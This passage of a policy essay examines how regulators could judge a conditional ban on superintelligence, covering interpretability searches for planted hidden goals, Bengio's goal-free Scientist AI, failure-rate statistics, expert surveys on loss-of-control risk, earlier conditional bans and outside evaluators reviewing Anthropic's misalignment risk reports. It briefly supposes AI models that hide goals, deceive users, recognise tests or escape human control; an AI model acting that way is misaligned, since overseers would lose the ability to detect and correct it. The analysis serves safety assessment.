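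That is a great improvement, but it is still 130 times as high as 1 in 10,000. To reach 1 in 10,000, the method could miss no more than about one hidden goal in 2,600. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to plant hidden goals in about 7,900 models and test the method on them without a single miss. The planted goals would also have to resemble those that a superintelligence might develop by itself, and nobody knows what those look like.

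Interpretability could contribute to a safety case sooner by finding faults than by ruling them out. One clear sign of a hidden goal is enough to stop a project, even if the method that found it is far too weak to show that a project is safe. Developers should not respond by training the model until the sign disappears, because training might remove the sign and leave the goal.

### A system without goals

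In 2025, Yoshua Bengio proposed avoiding the problem of bad goals by building a system with no goals. His "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would not take actions itself. People could use it for research and to estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

Bengio would have to show that training an AI to give accurate answers doesn't produce a system that chooses answers for their effects. If a trusted AI predicted that a bank would fail, depositors might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded successful predictions would then reward that one, even if the bank had been sound. The training method would have to remove any reward for influencing the outcome.

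The claim would also have to cover how people use the system. Someone can turn a question-answering machine into an agent by repeatedly asking which step is most likely to make money and having a simple program carry out each answer. Estimates of rare harms are again hard to check, since testing a forecast of one in a million takes millions of comparable cases.

Even so, the proposal helps because it bases the argument for safety on the system's design, not on the system being too weak to cause harm. Such an argument need not fail as the system improves. The system's developers would still need the scientific consensus that the 2025 statement calls for.

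### Formal guarantees and theory

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system has an exactly stated property. Because AI systems are now so capable at mathematics, finding the proof is becoming less of an obstacle than stating the right property and showing that the proof holds for the real world.

Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses in proofs about software. A proof can contain a mistake, though better checking tools make this less likely. The more fundamental weakness is that a proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Engineers could prove that the hospital's program never exceeds the maximum dose in its database, but a typing error in the database could still kill a patient. For an AI that acts in the world, the description would have to include the people it deals with.

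Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) starts from the fact that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". The risk from a flawed analysis can easily exceed the risk that a safety case reports. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure.

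*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further and argues that no AI can ever be fit for safety-critical use. On its account, safety engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and developers use machine learning precisely because they can't list all the rules a system should follow. The same reasoning would rule out aircraft, whose designers have never had a complete list of failures either and make up for it with spare capacity, backup systems and accident investigations. The argument does identify a real difficulty for a superintelligence, since an accident might leave nobody able to investigate it.

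Guarantees about a superintelligence's output are more promising than guarantees about its character. If the system only proves theorems, a proof checker can verify each proof regardless of the system's motives, but most other work has no equally reliable check.

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to make theory useful without a complete proof of safety. Its researchers combine mathematics with small experiments that imitate the difficulty of supervising something more capable than oneself. They might show, for example, that one family of training methods works despite a particular obstacle while another fails. AI could speed up the work by proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. Such a theory could support a safety case only if its predictions about large models proved correct and its assumptions held for the superintelligence itself. A proof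 that a method fails could be useful much sooner, because it would give companies a reason to abandon it and governments a reason to slow down.

### Learning from deployed systems

Many engineers would say people learn to build safe machines mainly by using them. Airliners depend on software whose failure rate nobody could establish in advance. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, observes that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates low enough for aircraft, yet flying is very safe. Manufacturers change proven designs gradually, keep backups and learn from failures. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a series of small improvements, each in service long enough to build a convincing record, could in principle lead to extreme reliability.

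Deployed AI systems produce evidence faster than any laboratory can. A service that handles a billion tasks a day completes three million in about four minutes. The tasks are real, so the system cannot recognise them as tests, and users try things testers would not think of. Mistakes by today's systems are usually recoverable, so this is the best time to find them. A ban that also stopped the use and study of weaker systems would deprive researchers of this evidence.

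However, repairs bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies running, a fault that rare would appear 200 times a year. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining an AI may change far more than the behaviour its developers meant to correct.

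A good record is also weaker evidence about the next model than people tend to assume. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successes in a row, the estimated chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe generations of AI, the eleventh would have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,998 safe generations. The formula overstates the risk if developers understand why the earlier models were safe, because it leaves out what they know about how their models work. It also depends on the next generation resembling the last, so it understates the risk if Irving is right about a phase shift.

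Developers could learn more from each generation of models by predicting its behaviour before training. A company would tell the regulator how often it expects a model to deceive users or exceed its instructions, and which methods it expects to reduce those rates. If the predictions held for several models in a row, each much more capable than the last, they would be much stronger evidence for the theory behind them than unexplained good behaviour. The regulator could also require small increases in capability, each followed by a period of use long enough for rare faults to appear. Even then, nobody could test the first prediction about a system more capable than all its examiners until someone had built that system.

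## Finding out whether scientists agree

Officials cannot judge for themselves whether a safety case for a superintelligence is sound, so under the 2025 statement they would wait until scientists agree. People defer to scientists on many subjects, and *Second level evidence for future-proof science* gives a good reason for doing so. The evidence behind a mature scientific claim is too extensive and specialised for one person to master, and someone who spent years on it would still see it from a single, possibly biased, point of view. But scientists can also agree for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and counting how many agree doesn't show why they do.

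### When agreement is evidence

In 1956 leading American geneticists wrote a report for the National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They presented a united view, although they disagreed considerably about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, uses the case to show that a consensus justifies belief only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Luck, a common bias and a wish to speak with one voice are rival explanations. Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the likeliest one, each of them a matter of degree:

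- The scientists use the same standards of evidence and the same concepts.
- Varied lines of evidence appear to support the same claim.
- The scientists who agree are socially diverse.

AI researchers do not yet meet the first condition, since two people who call a system "safe" may mean levels of risk that differ a thousandfold. A regulator can fix much of this by asking whether the risk is below a specific number, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent loss of control. The second condition is harder to meet. If one company supplied the models, data and money for behavioural tests, interpretability and theory, a single mistake could affect all three, even though they look like separate lines of evidence.

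Agreement among people who share sources and assumptions adds little evidence, however many of them agree. The correction for correlated trials of an AI model also applies to opinions. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of only 0.05, then 1,000 experts provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

AI models are an extreme case of survey respondents whose answers are not independent, because developers train them on much the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about human extinction, almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. If the correlation between any two models' answers were 0.5, the 241 answers would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

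The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. In a later article, he adds that the scientists must be willing to state the claim "without caveats or hedging". He reports that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these criteria.

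A test this strict suits an irreversible decision, because approving a dangerous system is worse than delaying a safe one. But the historical record behind the test is weaker than it sounds. Large and diverse scientific communities are mostly recent, so many of the claims they accept have had little time to fail, and historians have to guess how many scientists accepted a claim in 1900. Even if 300 qualifying claims had all held up, we could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 fail. That bound is far above the risk limits that regulators set for reactors.

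The test also suits established facts better than forecasts. Scientists can call it a fact that a virus causes COVID-19, but a careful scientist would hedge any forecast about a machine that nobody has built. Asking whether a risk is below a stated probability helps here as well, since someone can agree to that without hedging. Legislators could also choose a lower threshold, because the 2025 statement asks only for a "broad" consensus. Miller does not require unanimity either. He considers it a matter of consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it.

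### What a survey can prove

Surveys measure opinion on an exact statement at a known date. The main difficulty is getting people to answer. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that takes ten seconds. A colleague at each scientist's own university sends a short email with a link to one statement, and the scientist picks one of five degrees of agreement. The team invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to a statement about the cause of COVID-19. About a third (6,807) responded, which is a high rate for a survey of this size.

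The two-thirds who did not answer can still matter. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 experts whether a project's risk is below the legal limit, and 300 answer, of whom 270 (90 per cent) agree that it is. The share of all 1,000 who agree could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of the other 700 agree, to 97 per cent, if they all do. The usual margin of error, about three percentage points here, does not cover this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the people who answered were typical of everyone asked.

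Under Vickers's criterion, 950 of the 1,000 experts would have to agree. This would require agreement from 680 of the 700 who did not reply, or 97 per cent, which is a higher share than among those who replied. A survey can prove that 95 per cent of a group agree only if at least 95 per cent of the group respond.

A regulator can learn much more by following up with a few of the experts who didn't reply than by inviting thousands of new ones. It could pick 70 of the 700 at random and telephone them until they all answered. If 49 agreed, the best estimate would be that 490 of the 700 agree, and the estimate for all 1,000 experts would fall from 90 to 76 per cent.

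### Counting papers

Researchers can also count the positions taken in published papers. The best-known example is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), in which John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the 4,014 that addressed the question, 97 per cent endorsed human causation.

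Critics disputed both how Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts and which ones they included in the total. The economist Richard Tol argued that the search terms produced an unrepresentative sample and that the raters were inconsistent, although he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation. David Legates and colleagues found that only 41 of the 11,944 abstracts, or 0.3 per cent, explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the recent warming. The two percentages measure different things. Cook and colleagues counted implicit endorsements and left out papers that took no position, whereas Legates and colleagues required an explicit statement and counted papers without a position as not agreeing.

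The second denominator is a poor choice because few papers restate what readers already accept. Cook and colleagues also asked scientists to rate their own papers, and 97 per cent of the papers rated as taking a position again endorsed human causation. This check is the strongest part of their work because it doesn't depend on an outsider's reading of an abstract.

Counting papers would work much less well for superintelligence. Vickers and colleagues point out that the exact statement a regulator cares about may appear nowhere in the literature. Researchers who consider superintelligence a fantasy rarely write papers about how to control it, so a count would leave most of them out. A literature search also covers years of work, a serious drawback when a model released in September can be out of date by November.

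### Grading evidence and agreement separately

An assessment panel reads the research and reports what the evidence supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rates agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence.

Rating agreement separately from evidence would be valuable for AI. Suppose 95 per cent of researchers believe that a new training method keeps a superintelligence obedient, but they all rely on one company's experiments with weaker models. A survey would show overwhelming agreement. On the IPCC's scales, the same finding would have high agreement but limited evidence, so a regulator would know to ask for more experiments before relying on it.

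Panels have two weaknesses of their own. Their members negotiate a common text, so they face the same temptation as the geneticists of 1956. Miller describes such a group position as one that members jointly accept, even if not all of them believe it. A panel could reduce this danger by holding a secret ballot on each main finding and publishing the result. Panels are also slow. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each full assessment, but an AI panel would need to publish updates within months.

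### Whom to ask

In the example above, suppose that 180 of the 300 people who answered work for AI companies, and that 174 of them (97 per cent) agree. Of the other 120, only 96 (80 per cent) agree. The combined figure of 90 per cent hides that the project passes Vickers's threshold among company staff but fails it among everyone else. The combined figure also depends on who replied. If companies employ 400 of the 1,000 people on the list, weighting each group by its share of the list lowers the figure to 87 per cent.

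The 17-point gap does not prove that employees are biased. They may own shares that would gain value if the project went ahead, but they may also have seen unpublished results, or have joined the company because they were already confident. A regulator could separate these explanations by giving the independent experts the same confidential evidence and asking them again. If their support rose to nearly 97 per cent, the evidence would account for most of the gap. Financial interests can also make researchers less supportive, since some work for campaign groups that raise money by warning about AI.

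Anonymity does not remove experts' financial conflicts of interest. MIT Sloan describes a 2025 study in which experts rated AI risks over three rounds. The organisers collected answers anonymously and reported only totals to limit the influence of individual interests. They also kept anyone with competing interests out of the design and analysis. Anonymity protects employees from pressure by their employers, but those who own shares in the company still have a financial interest. Reporting only totals also prevents readers from comparing employees' answers with those of other experts.

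Leaving out company scientists altogether would be worse. Vickers and colleagues did so, partly because they rarely have public email addresses. That did little harm when the subject was COVID-19, but many of the people who know most about the leading AI models work for the companies that build them.

Regulators also have to decide how specialised an expert must be. Vickers and colleagues prefer broad fields such as physics or biology, because small groups of specialists can become echo chambers and because people have used the label "true expert" to exclude important voices. The choice can change the answer a great deal, so a ministry could get the result it wanted by choosing whom to survey. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group made up largely of junior AI professionals put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, such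 as human extinction, above 10 per cent. In the largest survey of published AI researchers described below, 38 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Researchers' expectations also differ by region. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect AI to surpass humans significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. A consensus confined to one country would meet neither Miller's third condition nor Vickers's criterion, and it would do little to persuade other governments to respect a ban or to end one.

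Because the 2025 statement says "will be done", two surveys are needed. One would ask computer scientists whether a method of control works, and the other would ask people who study competition, espionage and arms control whether developers will use it. If a single survey combined the two questions, nobody could tell which part a doubtful expert doubted. A regulator needs experts to accept both parts, and fewer may accept both than accept each one separately. If 95 in 100 experts think the method works and 95 in 100 think developers will use it, as few as 90 may think both.

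### What AI researchers expect

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper covers surveys only up to 2023. Most questions went to a random subset of the sample. In the table, "disempowerment" means a loss of human power as permanent and severe as extinction.

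| Question to AI researchers in 2023 | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes either | 661 | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause either within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if AI surpasses humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% |

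The first two rows cannot both be right, because extinction from an inability to control AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each question, and the mention of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine. Other changes in wording had larger effects. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

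Of those who answered, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. But the response rate was only 15 per cent, which makes worst-case limits almost useless, because the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent.

Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several checks that make a large error unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have chosen to reply out of worry about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as the full sample. People who had studied in Asia responded less often and gave higher risks, so the overall figure is probably slightly too low. These checks give good reason to trust that typical researchers thought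 the risk was a few per cent, but they do not show that the researchers were right.

One forecast from the same survey has already failed badly. The researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. The 2047 date could be wrong too. Opinions may also have changed a lot since 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for machines that surpass people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

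None of the questions was about whether superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably. The closest was about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, which 61 per cent of respondents considered unlikely or very unlikely. More than half thought that getting machines to do what people want, rather than what they literally ask for, was harder than other problems in AI, and 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These answers make it unlikely that scientists already agree that superintelligence will be safe.

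Scher and colleagues go further and claim a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. They cite the 38 per cent figure, which describes a minority. The survey supports them better if "significant" means a chance of at least 5 per cent, since 58 per cent of researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes that high. Even then, about two-fifths of researchers would reject the claim, which leaves agreement well short of what Vickers requires. The case for keeping a ban does not need such a consensus, however, because under the 2025 statement it is enough that scientists have not agreed that superintelligence can be built safely.

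### What forecasters expect

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also questions superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in the tournament gave 3 per cent.

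Spread evenly over 78 years, 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would satisfy the 1 in 10,000 limit for damage to a reactor core. The AI experts' figure is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is over the limit. But both estimates combine the chance that anyone builds a dangerous AI with the danger if they do. A superforecaster who thinks superintelligence is impossible this century would give a tiny number even if they had no opinion about whether it could be controlled.

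Past accuracy does not settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Success over three years is also only weak evidence of skill at predicting the next 75.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, which it surveys repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one,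 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers are more useful to a regulator than the earlier ones, because AI in the rapid future comes close to superintelligence. A 10 per cent chance by 2100 averages about 1 in 700 a year, 14 times the reactor limit. But the question did not cover a world in which AI takes permanent control without killing anyone, and it did not specify what safeguards developers would use. An expert might give 10 per cent for an unregulated race and 0.1 per cent for a single, closely inspected project.

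The median expert expects AGI later than many companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least nine-tenths of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, the two answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The panel's opinions changed little over nine months. Of the participants who had answered a similar question in 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale.

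The wording matters here too, because the question was about what the panel would agree on. In the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, a reader objected to how the institute had reported an earlier question of this kind. The institute had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and presented the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of their colleagues would choose that description, the average would be 23 per cent even if none of them expected rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

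### What the international bodies agree on

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research on AI safety. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Chinese academics, officials of several governments and campaigners who want to ban superintelligence. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), lists research problems the participants agreed deserve attention, such as how to measure the risk of losing control and how to monitor AI systems after release. They did not agree that anyone had solved these problems, so the title could easily mislead a minister. *The Singapore Consensus* states that current science does not fully cover all the risks, and that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

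People who disagree about the danger can sign such a document for opposite reasons, just as two doctors can order the same scan when one expects to find a tumour and the other expects to rule it out. The document is still useful to a regulator because it lists problems that both sides consider unsolved. A developer applying to build a superintelligence could show which of them it had solved.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 33 governments backed the first edition. It summarises research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies, and reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. A government could ask the report's contributors to rate the evidence and the level of expert agreement separately for each finding.

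These two documents are not independent. The organisers of the Singapore meeting based their draft largely on the first edition of the safety report. Bengio also sat on their planning committee with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and all three signed the 2025 statement. This doesn't make either document wrong, and the organisers revised the draft after several rounds of comments from a much more varied group. But if future editions of both declared superintelligence safe, a regulator should not count them as two independent confirmations.

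In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a body with a broader base, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary that does not prescribe policy. Governments that distrust a report led from Canada or a meeting held in Singapore may find the panel easier to accept. Its mandate excludes military AI, so its members could not assess whether armed forces would follow the rules. At 95 per cent agreement, no more than two members could dissent, but 40 people are too few to be the large community that Vickers has in mind. A panel is better placed to examine the evidence in depth and write the question, which a much larger survey could then put to scientists in the field.

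### Why experts disagree

Koçak and colleagues suggest that experts rarely disagree because some have not seen the latest results, so a good summary of those results may not bring them together. They used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from the Lex Fridman podcast into the premises behind them, and paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently have held both conclusions, compared with 37 per cent for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs. The speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts.

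A podcast host chooses guests who are interesting to listen to, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't show how divided scientists are. The finding about causes is more informative, and it matches the result of an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months and barely changed their minds. The finding suggests that further tests of today's models will not produce a consensus unless the two sides expect different results from them. If leading optimists, pessimists and developers predicted each new model's behaviour before training, and one side was repeatedly right, the other would have a reason to revise its view.

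*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The second expects whichever country or company builds it first to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without either outcome. One of the writers, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, and the other two camps might describe themselves differently. The division still shows how the word "controllable" can mislead. People in the second camp would answer yes if a survey asked whether its developers could control a superintelligence, although many of them fear what those developers would do with it.

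The third camp includes most of the sceptics, such as Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun. Many less famous researchers share their doubts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 64 per cent of respondents rejected the idea that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people answered that survey. In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. In the AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent thought public concern about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

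People can be optimistic about AI in general and still worry seriously about its worst outcomes. In the same survey, 68 per cent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Someone would not drive across a new bridge if engineers gave it a 5 per cent chance of collapse, even if they expected it to be a success.

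A survey should distinguish experts who doubt that superintelligence will be built soon from those who doubt that it would be dangerous. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts think nobody will build a superintelligence this century, 30 expect one that stays under control and 30 expect one that escapes. If asked whether AI is likely to escape human control this century, 70 will say no. But only 30 of those 70 expect a superintelligence to stay under control, and the other 40 might be alarmed if a company came close to building one. The survey should ask everyone to assume that a named developer is about to build a superintelligence with the safeguards in its application, and to estimate the chance that people lose control.

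## Deciding that the conditions have been met

Once the safety case and the surveys are complete, somebody has to declare that both conditions of the 2025 statement have been met, but the statement doesn't specify who. Scientists and governments have imposed conditional bans before, and three of these show how much depends on who judges whether the conditions have been met.

### Three earlier conditional bans

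| Ban | Condition | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Hazards better understood, or a way to contain them | Scientists at a conference, then a US funding agency | Graded safety rules replaced the pause in 1976 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety resolved, and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | One scientist broke the ban in 2018, and nobody had lifted it a decade later |
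| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990, using the best scientific advice | Three-quarters of votes in an international commission | Scientists agreed on a method for setting catches, but the ban stayed |

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it began to relax them within three years.

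For some of the riskier experiments, the rules required researchers to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million could survive under specified conditions outside the laboratory. Researchers could check this figure in days, because a few drops of culture contain 100 million cells. Showing that an AI fails less than once in 100 million tasks would take about 300 million independent trials.

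The closest model for the 2025 statement comes from a December 2015 summit on human gene editing, held by American, Chinese and British science academies. The organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, eggs or sperm "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Laboratory research could continue. The organisers did not explain how to measure consensus or appoint anyone to declare it.

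In 2017 a report from the US National Academies weakened the second condition. It accepted future trials for serious diseases under strict criteria, which included continuing public participation but not consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He treated the 2017 report as support for his plan, although parents can protect their children from HIV in much safer ways. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No one was officially responsible for judging whether the conditions had been met, so He had been able to decide for himself that his work was acceptable.

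In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Berg, suggested a clearer procedure. Countries would ban heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the evidence openly and found broad agreement in its own society. Governments did not adopt the plan. A third summit, in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still "unacceptable at this time", and in May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of that year, American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

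Since late 2015, Congress, by contrast, has used a clause in an annual spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, which it has done every year. A ban with an expiry date can therefore last, but legislators must regularly decide whether to keep it.

The whaling ban shows that agreement among scientists may not be enough to end a ban. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to reduce commercial catches to zero, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientific committee devised a procedure that calculates safe catches from population surveys and allows none from a stock below 54 per cent of its original size. The committee tested the procedure in simulations of a century of whaling, including some with badly wrong data, and recommended it unanimously. When the commission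 declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman resigned. The commission accepted the procedure a year later but refused to use it without an inspection scheme, and talks on that scheme broke down in 2006.

Lifting the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and won 27 votes out of 68, when it needed 51. Many members had come to oppose killing whales at all, so no evidence about whale numbers could have changed their votes. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

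People who think whaling is cruel have no reason to regret this outcome, but a government that had accepted the ban as a conservation measure could fairly complain that the terms had changed. The 2025 statement reduces this danger by making public buy-in a separate condition. People who object to superintelligence on moral grounds can then say so openly, without presenting their objection as scientific doubt.

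### Who would decide on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the restrictions in their draft treaty. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in their field and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might also demand solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power, though every extra condition would give a reluctant government another reason to refuse to end the restrictions.

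The treaty's first article forbids superintelligence outright, so permitting it would require an amendment. Only the Executive Council could adopt one, and only if all its members agreed. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council could ignore their recommendations. The treaty's technical body could test AI models and recommend new limits, and its director-general could change some limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous, but the body could not permit superintelligence.

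Either of the two governments could therefore keep the ban in place whatever the scientists found. They could also together end it without any scientific finding, because the articles on amendment and duration do not mention the suggested conditions. A treaty based on the 2025 statement would need to include the conditions in the article on amendments.

A bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's Senate office describes the bill's ban on superintelligence as permanent, so neither the agency nor its expert advisory board could license a superintelligent system. Even a developer with excellent evidence that its system was safe would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

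In March 2026, Sanders had already introduced a moratorium bill with an explicit ending. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium ends only if the new law "expressly terminates" it. Congress would therefore decide whether the condition had been met, and a construction company could not argue in court that a later safety law had satisfied it.

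ControlAI's draft British law contains no procedure for lifting its ban. The home secretary could inspect laboratories and suspend work but could not license a superintelligence. The ban has no expiry date, though individual orders can expire. Even an excellent safety case would barely help a developer accused of recklessness, because the court would have to disregard precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its creation. Parliament could repeal the ban, but the draft gives it no standard for deciding when to do so and gives developers nowhere to submit evidence.

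### The evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside two leading companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, for example by owning no shares in the company.

This was a large change from METR's previous arrangement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November METR published its first findings from the deeper access, and agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section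 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that a regulator would want to know about.

A regulator would also want to know the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. The public could read METR's conclusions but not check most of the reasoning. Companies have legitimate secrets, so a law could let them redact the public version while officials with security clearance read the whole report.

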